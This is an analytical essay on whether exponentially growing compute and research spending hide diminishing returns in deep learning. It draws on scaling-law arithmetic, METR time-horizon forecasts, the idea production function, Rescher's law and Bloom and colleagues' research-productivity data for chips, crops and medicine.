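# Diminishing Returns and Growing Investment: Is Rising Spending Holding Up Progress in Deep Learning?

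## Progress per year and progress per unit of input

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights, on large amounts of data. Today's chatbots, coding assistants and image generators are built with it. Their abilities have grown year after year, and so has developers' spending on chips, electricity, data and researchers. When each additional dollar or researcher adds less than the one before, economists speak of diminishing returns. A technology with diminishing returns can still improve at a steady yearly pace if spending on it rises fast enough to compensate. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning's steady progress depends on rising spending in this way.

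Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University, suspects that rising spending accounts for much of the progress. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public discussion of his essays on the subject, he wrote that the steady gains come from exponentially increasing inputs, and that this increase cannot continue forever. He added that the growth in inputs "may also be masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms".

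Others answer that capability per year is the measure that matters to anyone who uses, sells or regulates these systems, and that methods keep improving as budgets grow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a model reach the same performance with less computation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for the podcast 80,000 Hours, granted that one way of scaling up models had run into trouble, but thought the pessimists had probably been wrong on balance because companies found other things to scale.

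The two camps are partly talking about different ratios. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord calls AI progress impressive as a function of time but unimpressive as a function of resources. Both can be true. The dispute is over how long progress per year can stay impressive if progress per unit of input is not, and answering that takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### How developers build and measure a language model

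Most of the argument concerns language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it receives. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in mathematics, science or programming, and the software rewards successful attempts and adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned the reward. Using the trained model is called inference, and current models often write out long reasoning at this stage before they answer.

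Ord, talking to 80,000 Hours, compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets for each job. A company pays for pretraining once but for inference on every task.

All of these stages use compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forethought gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before. Money, researchers and data are also inputs, and a claim about "returns" means little unless the input is specified.

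On the output side, the oldest measure is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half yields 0.69, a probability of one tenth yields 2.30, and the overall loss is the average of such numbers over a long text. Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm, so it is 2 and 10 in these two cases. A lower loss is better, but it cannot fall to zero, because nobody could be certain that the next word wouldn't be "coffee". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, considers loss the best single measure to follow in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A good predictor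 of text is equivalent to a good compressor of it, and he regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Kaplan points out that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores also vary with the data set and the way text is split into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

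Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do measure the finished model, but each is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fitting one statistical model to the scores of about 200 AI models on about 40 benchmarks. It assigns each AI model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, much as chess ratings work for players and puzzles. It also estimates how fast scores on each benchmark rise with capability. The research group Epoch AI maintains a continuing version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scores about 154. The points have no meaning outside the scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that developers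 can tune a model to particular tests without improving it generally.

The time horizon has a more tangible unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and estimated the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. This was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty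 in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### The accounting identity

Progress per year and progress per unit of input are connected by a simple identity:

**progress per year = return per e-fold of input × yearly growth rate of input**

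An e-fold is a multiplication by e, about 2.718. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the input grows in a year. If S is the score and X is the input, then dS/dt = (dS/d ln X) × (d ln X/dt).

Suppose a score rises 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the return is 5 / 2.30 = 2.17 points per e-fold. If developers quadruple their compute every year, the growth rate is ln 4 = 1.39, and the score rises 2.17 × 1.39 = 3.0 points a year. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the growth rate is 0.34 and the score rises 0.7 points a year. If developers use the same amount of compute every year, however large, the growth rate is zero and the score gains no points from compute growth.

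Suppose a rival technology gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, but its developers only double their compute each year. It also improves by 3.0 points a year, so the two technologies look identical on a chart of performance over time. Over ten years, though, the rival needs about a thousand times its original compute, while the other technology needs about a million times.

Most published trends measure progress per year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits OpenAI's newly released figures for 13 models and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, some seven times faster. Higher returns, faster growth in compute or better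 methods could have produced these accelerations. Raschka takes the OpenAI data as confirmation that pretraining has not stalled, but wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz reports that Ord thinks the bend in the loss trend may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz considers this unlikely.

Better methods complicate the identity, because they can raise the score while compute stays the same. If the return is calculated from the historical record, as points gained divided by growth in compute, it includes the contribution of methods and overstates the gain from compute alone. The usual remedy is to count effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. Forethought cites estimates that compute rose about 4-fold a year while better algorithms divided the compute needed by about 3, so effective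 compute grew about 12-fold. At 5 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that makes 5.4 points a year, with 3.0 from more compute and 2.4 from better methods. The more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues, a sixfold yearly saving in compute, would raise the contribution of methods to 3.9 points.

In the Forethought essay, Ord gives better methods little credit because they don't change the shape of the curve. If quality required exponentially more compute before an improvement, it still does afterwards, only with a smaller constant in front. He is right about the curve, but a constant that shrinks threefold every year contributes as much to yearly progress as a threefold yearly increase in compute, and it requires no extra chips at training time. The important question is whether the constant would keep shrinking if budgets stopped growing. Researchers find better methods by running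 experiments, which also use compute, so a freeze might reduce the 2.4 points.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" to mean less gain per unit of input, the same gain per doubling of input (where each doubling takes more input than the last), or less gain per doubling. The three curves below use invented numbers to show how much these meanings differ. In each, the input X doubles from 1 to 2, then to 4 and 8.

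| Curve | Example | Return per unit | Return per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 × log₂ X | falls: 10, 5, 2.5 | constant: 10, 10, 10 |
| Power law, exponent below one | 10 × X^0.5 | falls: 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 | rises: 4.1, 5.9, 8.3 |
| Saturating | 100 − 50/X | falls: 25, 6.3, 1.6 | falls: 25, 12.5, 6.3 |

The return per unit of input falls on the logarithmic, power-law and saturating curves alike, so we can't tell which one applies from the fact that each dollar buys less than the last. Nor can we tell from falling research productivity, economists' finding that each researcher adds less than before. If the input doubles every year, progress is steady on the logarithmic curve, speeds up on the power law, and fades on the saturating curve, the only one of the three on which growing budgets can't sustain progress.

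Diminishing returns take more than one form in practice. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model shows accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The Forethought essay calls this very serious diminishing returns. That is true per unit of compute, but each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of accuracy across the whole chart, which can't continue indefinitely because accuracy stops at 100%. Ord's plots of what AI agents achieve as they spend more compute on a task show a saturating pattern, in which the agents' time horizons eventually level off. The cost of human work, by contrast, stays roughly proportional to the length of the task. Each of Ord's curves is for one fixed agent, however, so it doesn't show what a newer model could do with the same compute. Ord's better-known argument concerns pretraining loss, which falls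 according to power laws with tiny exponents.

The choice of scale can move a technology from one row of the table to another, even when the models and data are the same. Suppose the time horizon grows as the square root of compute. Each doubling of compute then adds more hours than the one before, which fits the power-law row, but it always adds half a doubling of the horizon, which fits the logarithmic row. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure settles which row is correct, because none is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. That seems correct, so a claim such as "returns are constant" always applies to a particular score. The objection is weaker against comparisons over time on one fixed scale than against claims about AI capability in general.

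### The S-curve, with effort along the bottom

Foster's *Innovation* (1986) plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it and describes the result as an S-curve. Performance improves slowly while engineers learn the basics, then steeply, then slowly again as the approach nears its limits. Later accounts are often looser about the horizontal axis. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, for example, allows "effort" to be time, resource investment or something similar. If a firm puts in the same effort every year, the curve has the same shape on either axis. But if effort grows exponentially, a curve that is already flattening when plotted against effort can look straight when plotted against time.

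Growing budgets can offset diminishing returns only up to a point, however, as the identity shows. In the example above, with a return of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute had to grow fourfold each year to sustain progress of 3 points a year. If the return drops to 2.5 points, the same pace requires sixteenfold growth each year. At 1 point, it requires thousandfold growth. No company could keep that up for long, so a technology close to its ceiling should show either slower progress or an abrupt jump in the growth of its inputs.

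In his discussion with Tremlett, Ord allows that a new curve may begin before the old one flattens. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference may each follow their own S-curve, and the long-run trend may be a stack of them, as with Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But he doubts that the next curve will always arrive in time. In February 2026 he expected some slowdown that year, though not necessarily much, and an appreciable one from 2027. The slowdown he expected for 2026 has not shown up in the time horizon, which now doubles in about half the seven months that METR reported in 2025. It is too early to judge his forecast for 2027 onward. Ord had also cautioned against relying too heavily on this measure because it takes little account of cost. Companies can raise the horizon by spending more on inference, even as the price of each completed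 task climbs.

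## Theory: how growing inputs can keep progress steady

In the earlier worked example, growing compute supplied 3.0 points of progress a year and better methods supplied another 2.4. How much of the 2.4 would survive a freeze on budgets depends on how research turns resources into better methods. Economists describe that step with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the research input and the level the technology has already reached. The standard version goes back to the growth economist Charles Jones:

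**dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ**

A is the level of the technology. In deep learning it usually stands for the efficiency of methods, so when A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute for the same performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the increase in A per year. E is the research input. Economists usually measure it by the number of researchers, but in work on AI it is often experiment compute, which companies use for research trials rather than for the final training run. θ is a constant that converts the units.

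The exponent λ determines how much the pace of progress rises when a company adds research input, E, at a given moment. Doubling E doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β determines how the current level of A affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives that rate, θ · A^(−β) · E^λ. If β is zero, the level of A makes no difference, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same input. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives estimates of β from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

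These values depend on the scale chosen for A. An essay collected by the OECD describes crop yields that rise by the same absolute amount each year under constant research effort, while their growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. One economist interprets this as ideas getting harder to find, and another as steady returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) suggests applying the equation to measures that should eventually grow exponentially when their inputs do. An efficiency multiplier fits that description, but a score that rises by a steady number of points each year, such as the ECI, behaves more like the logarithm of A.

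### The steady state, and what happens when input slows

Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_E for the growth rate of E. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiating shows how g_A itself changes:

**(1/g_A) · dg_A/dt = λ·g_E − β·g_A**

Growing input pushes the growth rate up, and the increasing difficulty of new ideas drags it down. When the two balance, growth is constant:

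**g_A = (λ/β) · g_E**

Growth in A moves back toward this rate. When A grows faster, the drag exceeds the push and growth slows, and the reverse happens when A grows more slowly. If λ/β is 0.95, roughly what Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI in 2025, and experiment compute grows fourfold a year, then g_E is 1.39, g_A is 1.32, and methods become 3.7 times as efficient each year.

The steady-state growth rate does not depend on the level of E. A company with ten times the experiment compute of its rival has better methods, but once both reach the steady state, its methods improve no faster. Because g_A is constant while E keeps growing, each unit of research input contributes less and less growth. The equation therefore predicts falling research productivity even when progress is perfectly steady.

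Now suppose experiment compute only doubles each year instead of quadrupling, which halves g_E. The steady-state growth of A also halves, to 0.66, or about 1.9-fold a year. The change takes time. Jones derives the time needed to cover half the distance from an old growth rate g₀ to a new steady rate g*:

**half-life = ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀) / (β·g*)**

In this example, it is about seven months if λ is 1 and fourteen months if λ is 0.5. For a national economy slowing from 2% growth to 1%, with β at 3, it is fourteen years. Adjustment in AI is faster because the inputs grow much faster, but a cut in the growth of experiments could still go unnoticed for a year.

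If E stops growing altogether, the equation has an exact solution, which Erdil and colleagues write out: A^β rises in a straight line. Starting from a growth rate g₀, this means

**A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)**

and the growth rate is g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t). After a while this is close to 1/(βt), whatever the fixed level of input. The table starts from methods that improve threefold a year and freezes the research input.

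| β | Efficiency gain after 1 year | Efficiency gain after 10 years | Growth rate in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7-fold | 334-fold | 41% a year |
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 12-fold | 10% a year |
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 3% a year |

Had growth continued at threefold a year, the ten-year gain would have been 59,049-fold. So a freeze greatly reduces progress even when β is small, though it never quite stops it. A shrinking input is worse. Jones (2022) shows in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a constant population of researchers produces unlimited progress at a slowing rate, while with a shrinking one, knowledge levels off at a ceiling. With λ and β both at 1, if a company started from threefold yearly progress and then halved its experiment compute every year, its efficiency would never exceed 2.6 times the original level.

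That ceiling comes from the shrinking input. The equation puts no upper limit on A and treats β as a constant. Fitting it to data therefore assumes that a technology never runs out of possible improvements, so a good fit is only weak evidence for that assumption.

### What exponential investment can hide

Suppose an input X grows exponentially, so that X = X₀·e^(gt). Then ln X = ln X₀ + gt. Because ln X is linear in time, a plot of performance against time has the same shape as a plot against ln X.

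Steady exponential growth in compute can completely hide a falling return per unit of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year for ten years and the score rises in a straight line over time, the last operation adds only about a millionth of what the first one added. A falling return per doubling, however, bends the line, whether the score is plotted against time or the logarithm of compute. Only faster growth in compute can make progress over time straight again. If the return per doubling drops by 10% a year, it halves in about six and a half years, and compute must then grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, as in the earlier example.

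If performance and the logarithm of an input both rise in straight lines over some period, the return per doubling of that input has held steady. This check only covers inputs that somebody has measured. If pretraining compute grows steadily while a company rapidly increases its spending on reinforcement learning or inference, the extra spending can hide a falling return to pretraining.

Studies of manufacturing costs face the same ambiguity. Under Wright's law, costs fall as a power of cumulative production, while under the general form of Moore's law they fall exponentially with time. Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, using early data to forecast later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with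 Moore's law close behind, and cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula with separate terms for time and production fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that ups and downs in yearly output don't help much in telling the laws apart, because cumulative production smooths them out. To separate the effect of effort from the passage of time, researchers need a period in which the growth of effort changed substantially.

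With logarithmic returns, each doubling of input adds as much progress as the last, so no level of input exhausts them. On ordinary axes the curve rises steeply and then seems to level off, but where it seems to do so depends on the range of inputs plotted. Because log(cX) = log c + log X, plotting a range ten times as wide gives the same curve shifted up by a constant, and the apparent plateau starts at ten times the input.

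A saturating curve does eventually flatten. In the earlier example, 100 − 50/X, each doubling of X halves the distance to the ceiling of 100. After ten doublings from X = 1, that distance is about 0.05 points, so all further doublings combined can't add more than that.

Pretraining loss has a floor of this kind, called the irreducible loss. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the loss as the floor plus K·C^(−κ), where C is compute, and uses κ = 0.063 for illustration. At that value, halving the distance to the floor takes about 60,000 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the distance shrinks by 8.4% a year, so the yearly gain falls by 23% over three years, which is easy to miss in noisy data. To keep the yearly gain constant, compute would have to grow ever faster and become infinite after about eleven and a half years.

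Lu concludes that continued scaling depends on repeated doublings in the efficiency of hardware, software and algorithms. With a fixed yearly energy budget and no efficiency gains, cumulative compute grows only linearly, so its logarithm grows more slowly every year. With regular doublings, the same budget supplies exponentially growing compute, so exponential growth in an input doesn't always require exponential growth in spending.

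### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that science as a whole had advanced at a constant pace while the resources going into it had grown exponentially. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, the law behind this is that knowledge is the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information yields only linear growth in knowledge.

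Rescher also argued that once economic limits ended the growth in resources, progress would undergo "logarithmic retardation", as quoted in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981). If scientists add the same amount of information every year, the total grows in proportion to time, knowledge grows as the logarithm of time, and the pace of progress falls as 1/t. In the idea production function, the growth rate of A also falls as 1/t when input is constant. The two accounts agree if Rescher's "knowledge" corresponds to the logarithm of A, as a capability score like the ECI also seems to.

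*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) gives his explanation for the rising cost. Scientists began with phenomena close to everyday temperatures, pressures and energies, which they could observe cheaply. Each generation of instruments opens a further region, and scientists soon exhaust its major findings. The next region requires instruments roughly ten times better. If each generation costs a fixed multiple of the last and yields about as many major findings, returns to spending are logarithmic. In this account, progress consists of one saturating curve after another, much like Ord's stack of S-curves. Rescher saw no absolute limit to discovery, but he expected its cost to keep rising.

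Historical evidence for the law is mixed. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithmic law held except in the early phases of each discipline, where returns were closer to the square root of effort. But the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated in cycles rather than smoothly following the logarithm of manpower. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead, returns were constant or even increasing, so much depends on what counts as a unit of knowledge. Cotton-Barratt (2015) later proposed a similar logarithmic relationship between resources and returns in research, with drug approvals and experience curves among the supporting cases.

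### From compute growth to time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this theory to forecast AI progress. They assume that METR's time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute. In their model, methods improve according to the idea production function, with experiment compute as the only input.

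Let ε be the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute, with methods held fixed. The growth rate of the horizon is then ε·(g_C + g_A). In the steady state g_A is (λ/β)·g_E. If companies divide their research and development compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and

**g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g**

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant and the horizon is a power law in effective compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. The numbers are consistent with one another. With their estimate of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is 0.89, so a seven-month doubling time implies that compute grew about 3.8-fold a year.

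Two steady trends cannot show that one caused the other, for the reason Sahal gave. Any other quantity that grew exponentially in those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit equally well. The causal claim comes from the assumption that experiment compute alone drives better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes built with the same methods. For most of the 30 data points, they estimated the horizon from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted straight lines to log horizon against log training compute, with a separate intercept for each pairing of model family and benchmark but one slope for all of them. The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the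 intercepts (the shared-slope R²).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that bends downward fit even better, with an R² of 0.972. A power law is therefore a good approximation over about four orders of magnitude, with some sign that returns per doubling fall at the top. The experiment tests how training compute affects the horizon when methods are fixed, but it does not test the more doubtful assumption, which concerns how methods improve.

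The model's estimates are imprecise, as its implied growth of A shows. This growth equals the growth of the horizon divided by ε, minus the growth of training compute. It comes to an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. They reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

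The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from seven to 14 months, the delay is 21 months when three doublings remain and 42 months when six remain. The downward-bending curve lengthens delays further, pushing back one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two. The model leaves out inference compute, and METR's latest doubling time is already much shorter than the trend behind the forecast.

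### Is experiment compute the only research input?

Whitfill and colleagues chose experiment compute as the sole research input partly to keep the algebra simple, and they tested that choice by adding researchers. The research input then becomes E^(1−α)·L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight on their labour. They set α to 0.67, from the same OpenAI estimates as before, and used a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) arrives at a similar weight, 0.7, from labour's share of American research spending. With researchers included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still counts in full and the number of researchers grows more slowly than experiment compute.

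The formula assumes that a company can always make up for a 1% shortage of compute with the same percentage of extra labour, however lopsided the mix becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one replaces the other. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, labour can increasingly replace missing compute, but if it is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits progress.

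Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, these companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But useful experiments may have to be close in size to the latest models, and experiments of that size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many frontier-scale experiments a company could afford, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this second estimate is right, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

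The data aren't enough to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The downward-bending forecast by Whitfill and colleagues instead puts training at only a tenth of total research and development compute. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed. Assuming a constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so only headcount can show how companies respond to prices.

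The number of frontier-scale experiments that researchers can run is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. If growth in both slows equally, this number is unaffected, and slower compute growth doesn't slow the improvement of methods at all. A general compute slowdown therefore has a smaller effect in the version of the model where compute and researchers can't replace each other than in the compute-only model.

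The table gives the long-run fall in horizon growth under each assumption about how methods improve, using fourfold yearly compute growth and a λ/β of 0.95.

| What drives better methods | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute only | −50% | −100% |
| Compute and researchers, staff still growing 1.6-fold a year | −43% | −86% |
| Methods keep improving at the old rate regardless of compute | −26% | −51% |

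The middle row differs slightly from the 45% that Whitfill and colleagues report because it uses a round figure for compute growth. The bottom row rests on the generous assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate indefinitely, but this is hard to rule out from historical records. Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields, no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than an equation with λ set to zero, in which research input has no effect.

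If AI systems did research, inference compute would supply labour, which would blur the distinction between labour and compute as inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute as a source of labour and leaves the possible shortage of compute for experiments to future work.

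## Economic records of research effort and its results

According to the idea production function, research productivity falls when research input grows but progress stays steady. Economists have looked for this pattern in older technologies, where decades of records show how long progress can continue after research productivity starts to fall.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected records of research effort and its results for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, has the same conclusion.

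### From research budgets to researchers

The definition of research productivity comes from rearranging an identity:

**growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers**

If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and a decade later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved. Many growth models follow the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model in assuming that research productivity stays constant (β = 0). Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

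For most of their cases they had figures for research and development (R&D) spending but no counts of researchers, so they divided spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. A company that spends $10 million when such graduates earn $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If its budget and graduates' earnings both double, it still has 200. Money spent on equipment counts as the number of graduates it could have hired. The method also allows for differences in ability, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

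Adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of wages would make research productivity seem to fall even in an economy where a fixed team of researchers sustained constant growth. As technology improves, wages rise faster than prices, so the same team costs more each year even after inflation.

Wages are a less suitable measure of research effort in deep learning, because much of the research budget pays for compute. Compute gets cheaper relative to wages, so the effective number of researchers grows more slowly than the number of experiments a company can run.

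### Moore's law

Moore's law is the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or 35% a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. By 2014 the effective number of researchers was 18 times as high as in 1971.

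If research effort in 1971 counts as one unit, doubling chip density then took two years with one unit of effort, or two unit-years. In 2014 it took two years with 18 units, or 36 unit-years. Since the growth rate stayed at 35% a year, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues report an average decline of 6.8% a year, which means productivity halved about every ten years.

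By 1991, research productivity had therefore dropped by roughly three quarters, and each doubling took far more research effort than it used to. Chips still improved by another factor of about 3,000 by 2014, so we can't tell from falling research productivity alone when a technology will stop improving.

When progress is steady, research productivity falls at exactly the rate at which effort grows. The 6.8% therefore measures how quickly the chip industry expanded its research, and it would have been 20% if steady progress had required research to grow by 20% a year. The parameter β is more informative because it compares the decline in productivity with the progress achieved. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of the transistor count raises the effort needed to keep up the pace by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at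 3.4, so each doubling of the economy's productivity raises the required effort more than tenfold.

By this measure, diminishing returns are milder for chips than for any other case in which research productivity fell, even though productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so quickly that it was worth paying for ever more researchers. Investment in deep learning is growing even faster, so research productivity in the field could fall very steeply even if β is low.

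The growth in effort still mattered a great deal. If the industry had kept research at its 1971 level, the formula for constant input, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, gives a gain of (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)⁵, or about a thousandfold, by 2014. The actual gain, at one doubling every two years, was about three millionfold. With constant research, chips would have gone through ten doublings instead of 21, and by 2014 the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

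The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the increase was eightfold. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold increase, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues had put the increase at 75-fold. Measuring AI research by following one successful company could exaggerate the growth in effort in the same way.

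Bloom and colleagues assumed that output grew by a constant 35% a year. They point out that any recent slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall in research productivity larger. The assumption is reasonable for a long-run average, but it means their calculation cannot show when chips began to approach a limit.

### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

The table gives the estimates from the 2017 working paper. A dash means that Bloom and colleagues did not estimate β, because they measured output in units other than a growth rate.

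| Case | β | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life in years | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | −6.8% | 10 | 1971–2014 |
| US economy | 3.4 | −5.3% | 13 | 1930–2015 |
| Corn, seed research | 7.2 | −9.9% | 7 | 1969–2009 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | −6.2% | 11 | 1969–2009 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 6.3 | −7.3% | 9 | 1969–2009 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | −4.4% | 16 | 1969–2009 |
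| Cotton, seed research | 2.5 | −3.4% | 21 | 1969–2009 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | −0.9 | +1.3% | rising | 1969–2009 |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.8 | −6.1% | 11 | 1969–2009 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | −3.3% | 21 | 1969–2009 |
| New drugs | – | −3.5% | 20 | 1970–2015 |
| Cancer, per publication | – | −0.6% | 116 | 1975–2006 |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | – | −5.7% | 12 | 1975–2006 |
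| Breast cancer, per publication | – | −6.1% | 11 | 1975–2006 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | – | −10.1% | 7 | 1975–2006 |
| Heart disease, per publication | – | −3.7% | 19 | 1968–2011 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | – | −7.2% | 10 | 1968–2011 |
| Firms, sales | 1.1 | −11.1% | 6 | three decades |
| Firms, market value | 0.9 | −9.2% | 8 | three decades |
| Firms, employment | 1.8 | −14.5% | 5 | three decades |
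| Firms, sales per worker | 1.1 | −4.5% | 15 | three decades |

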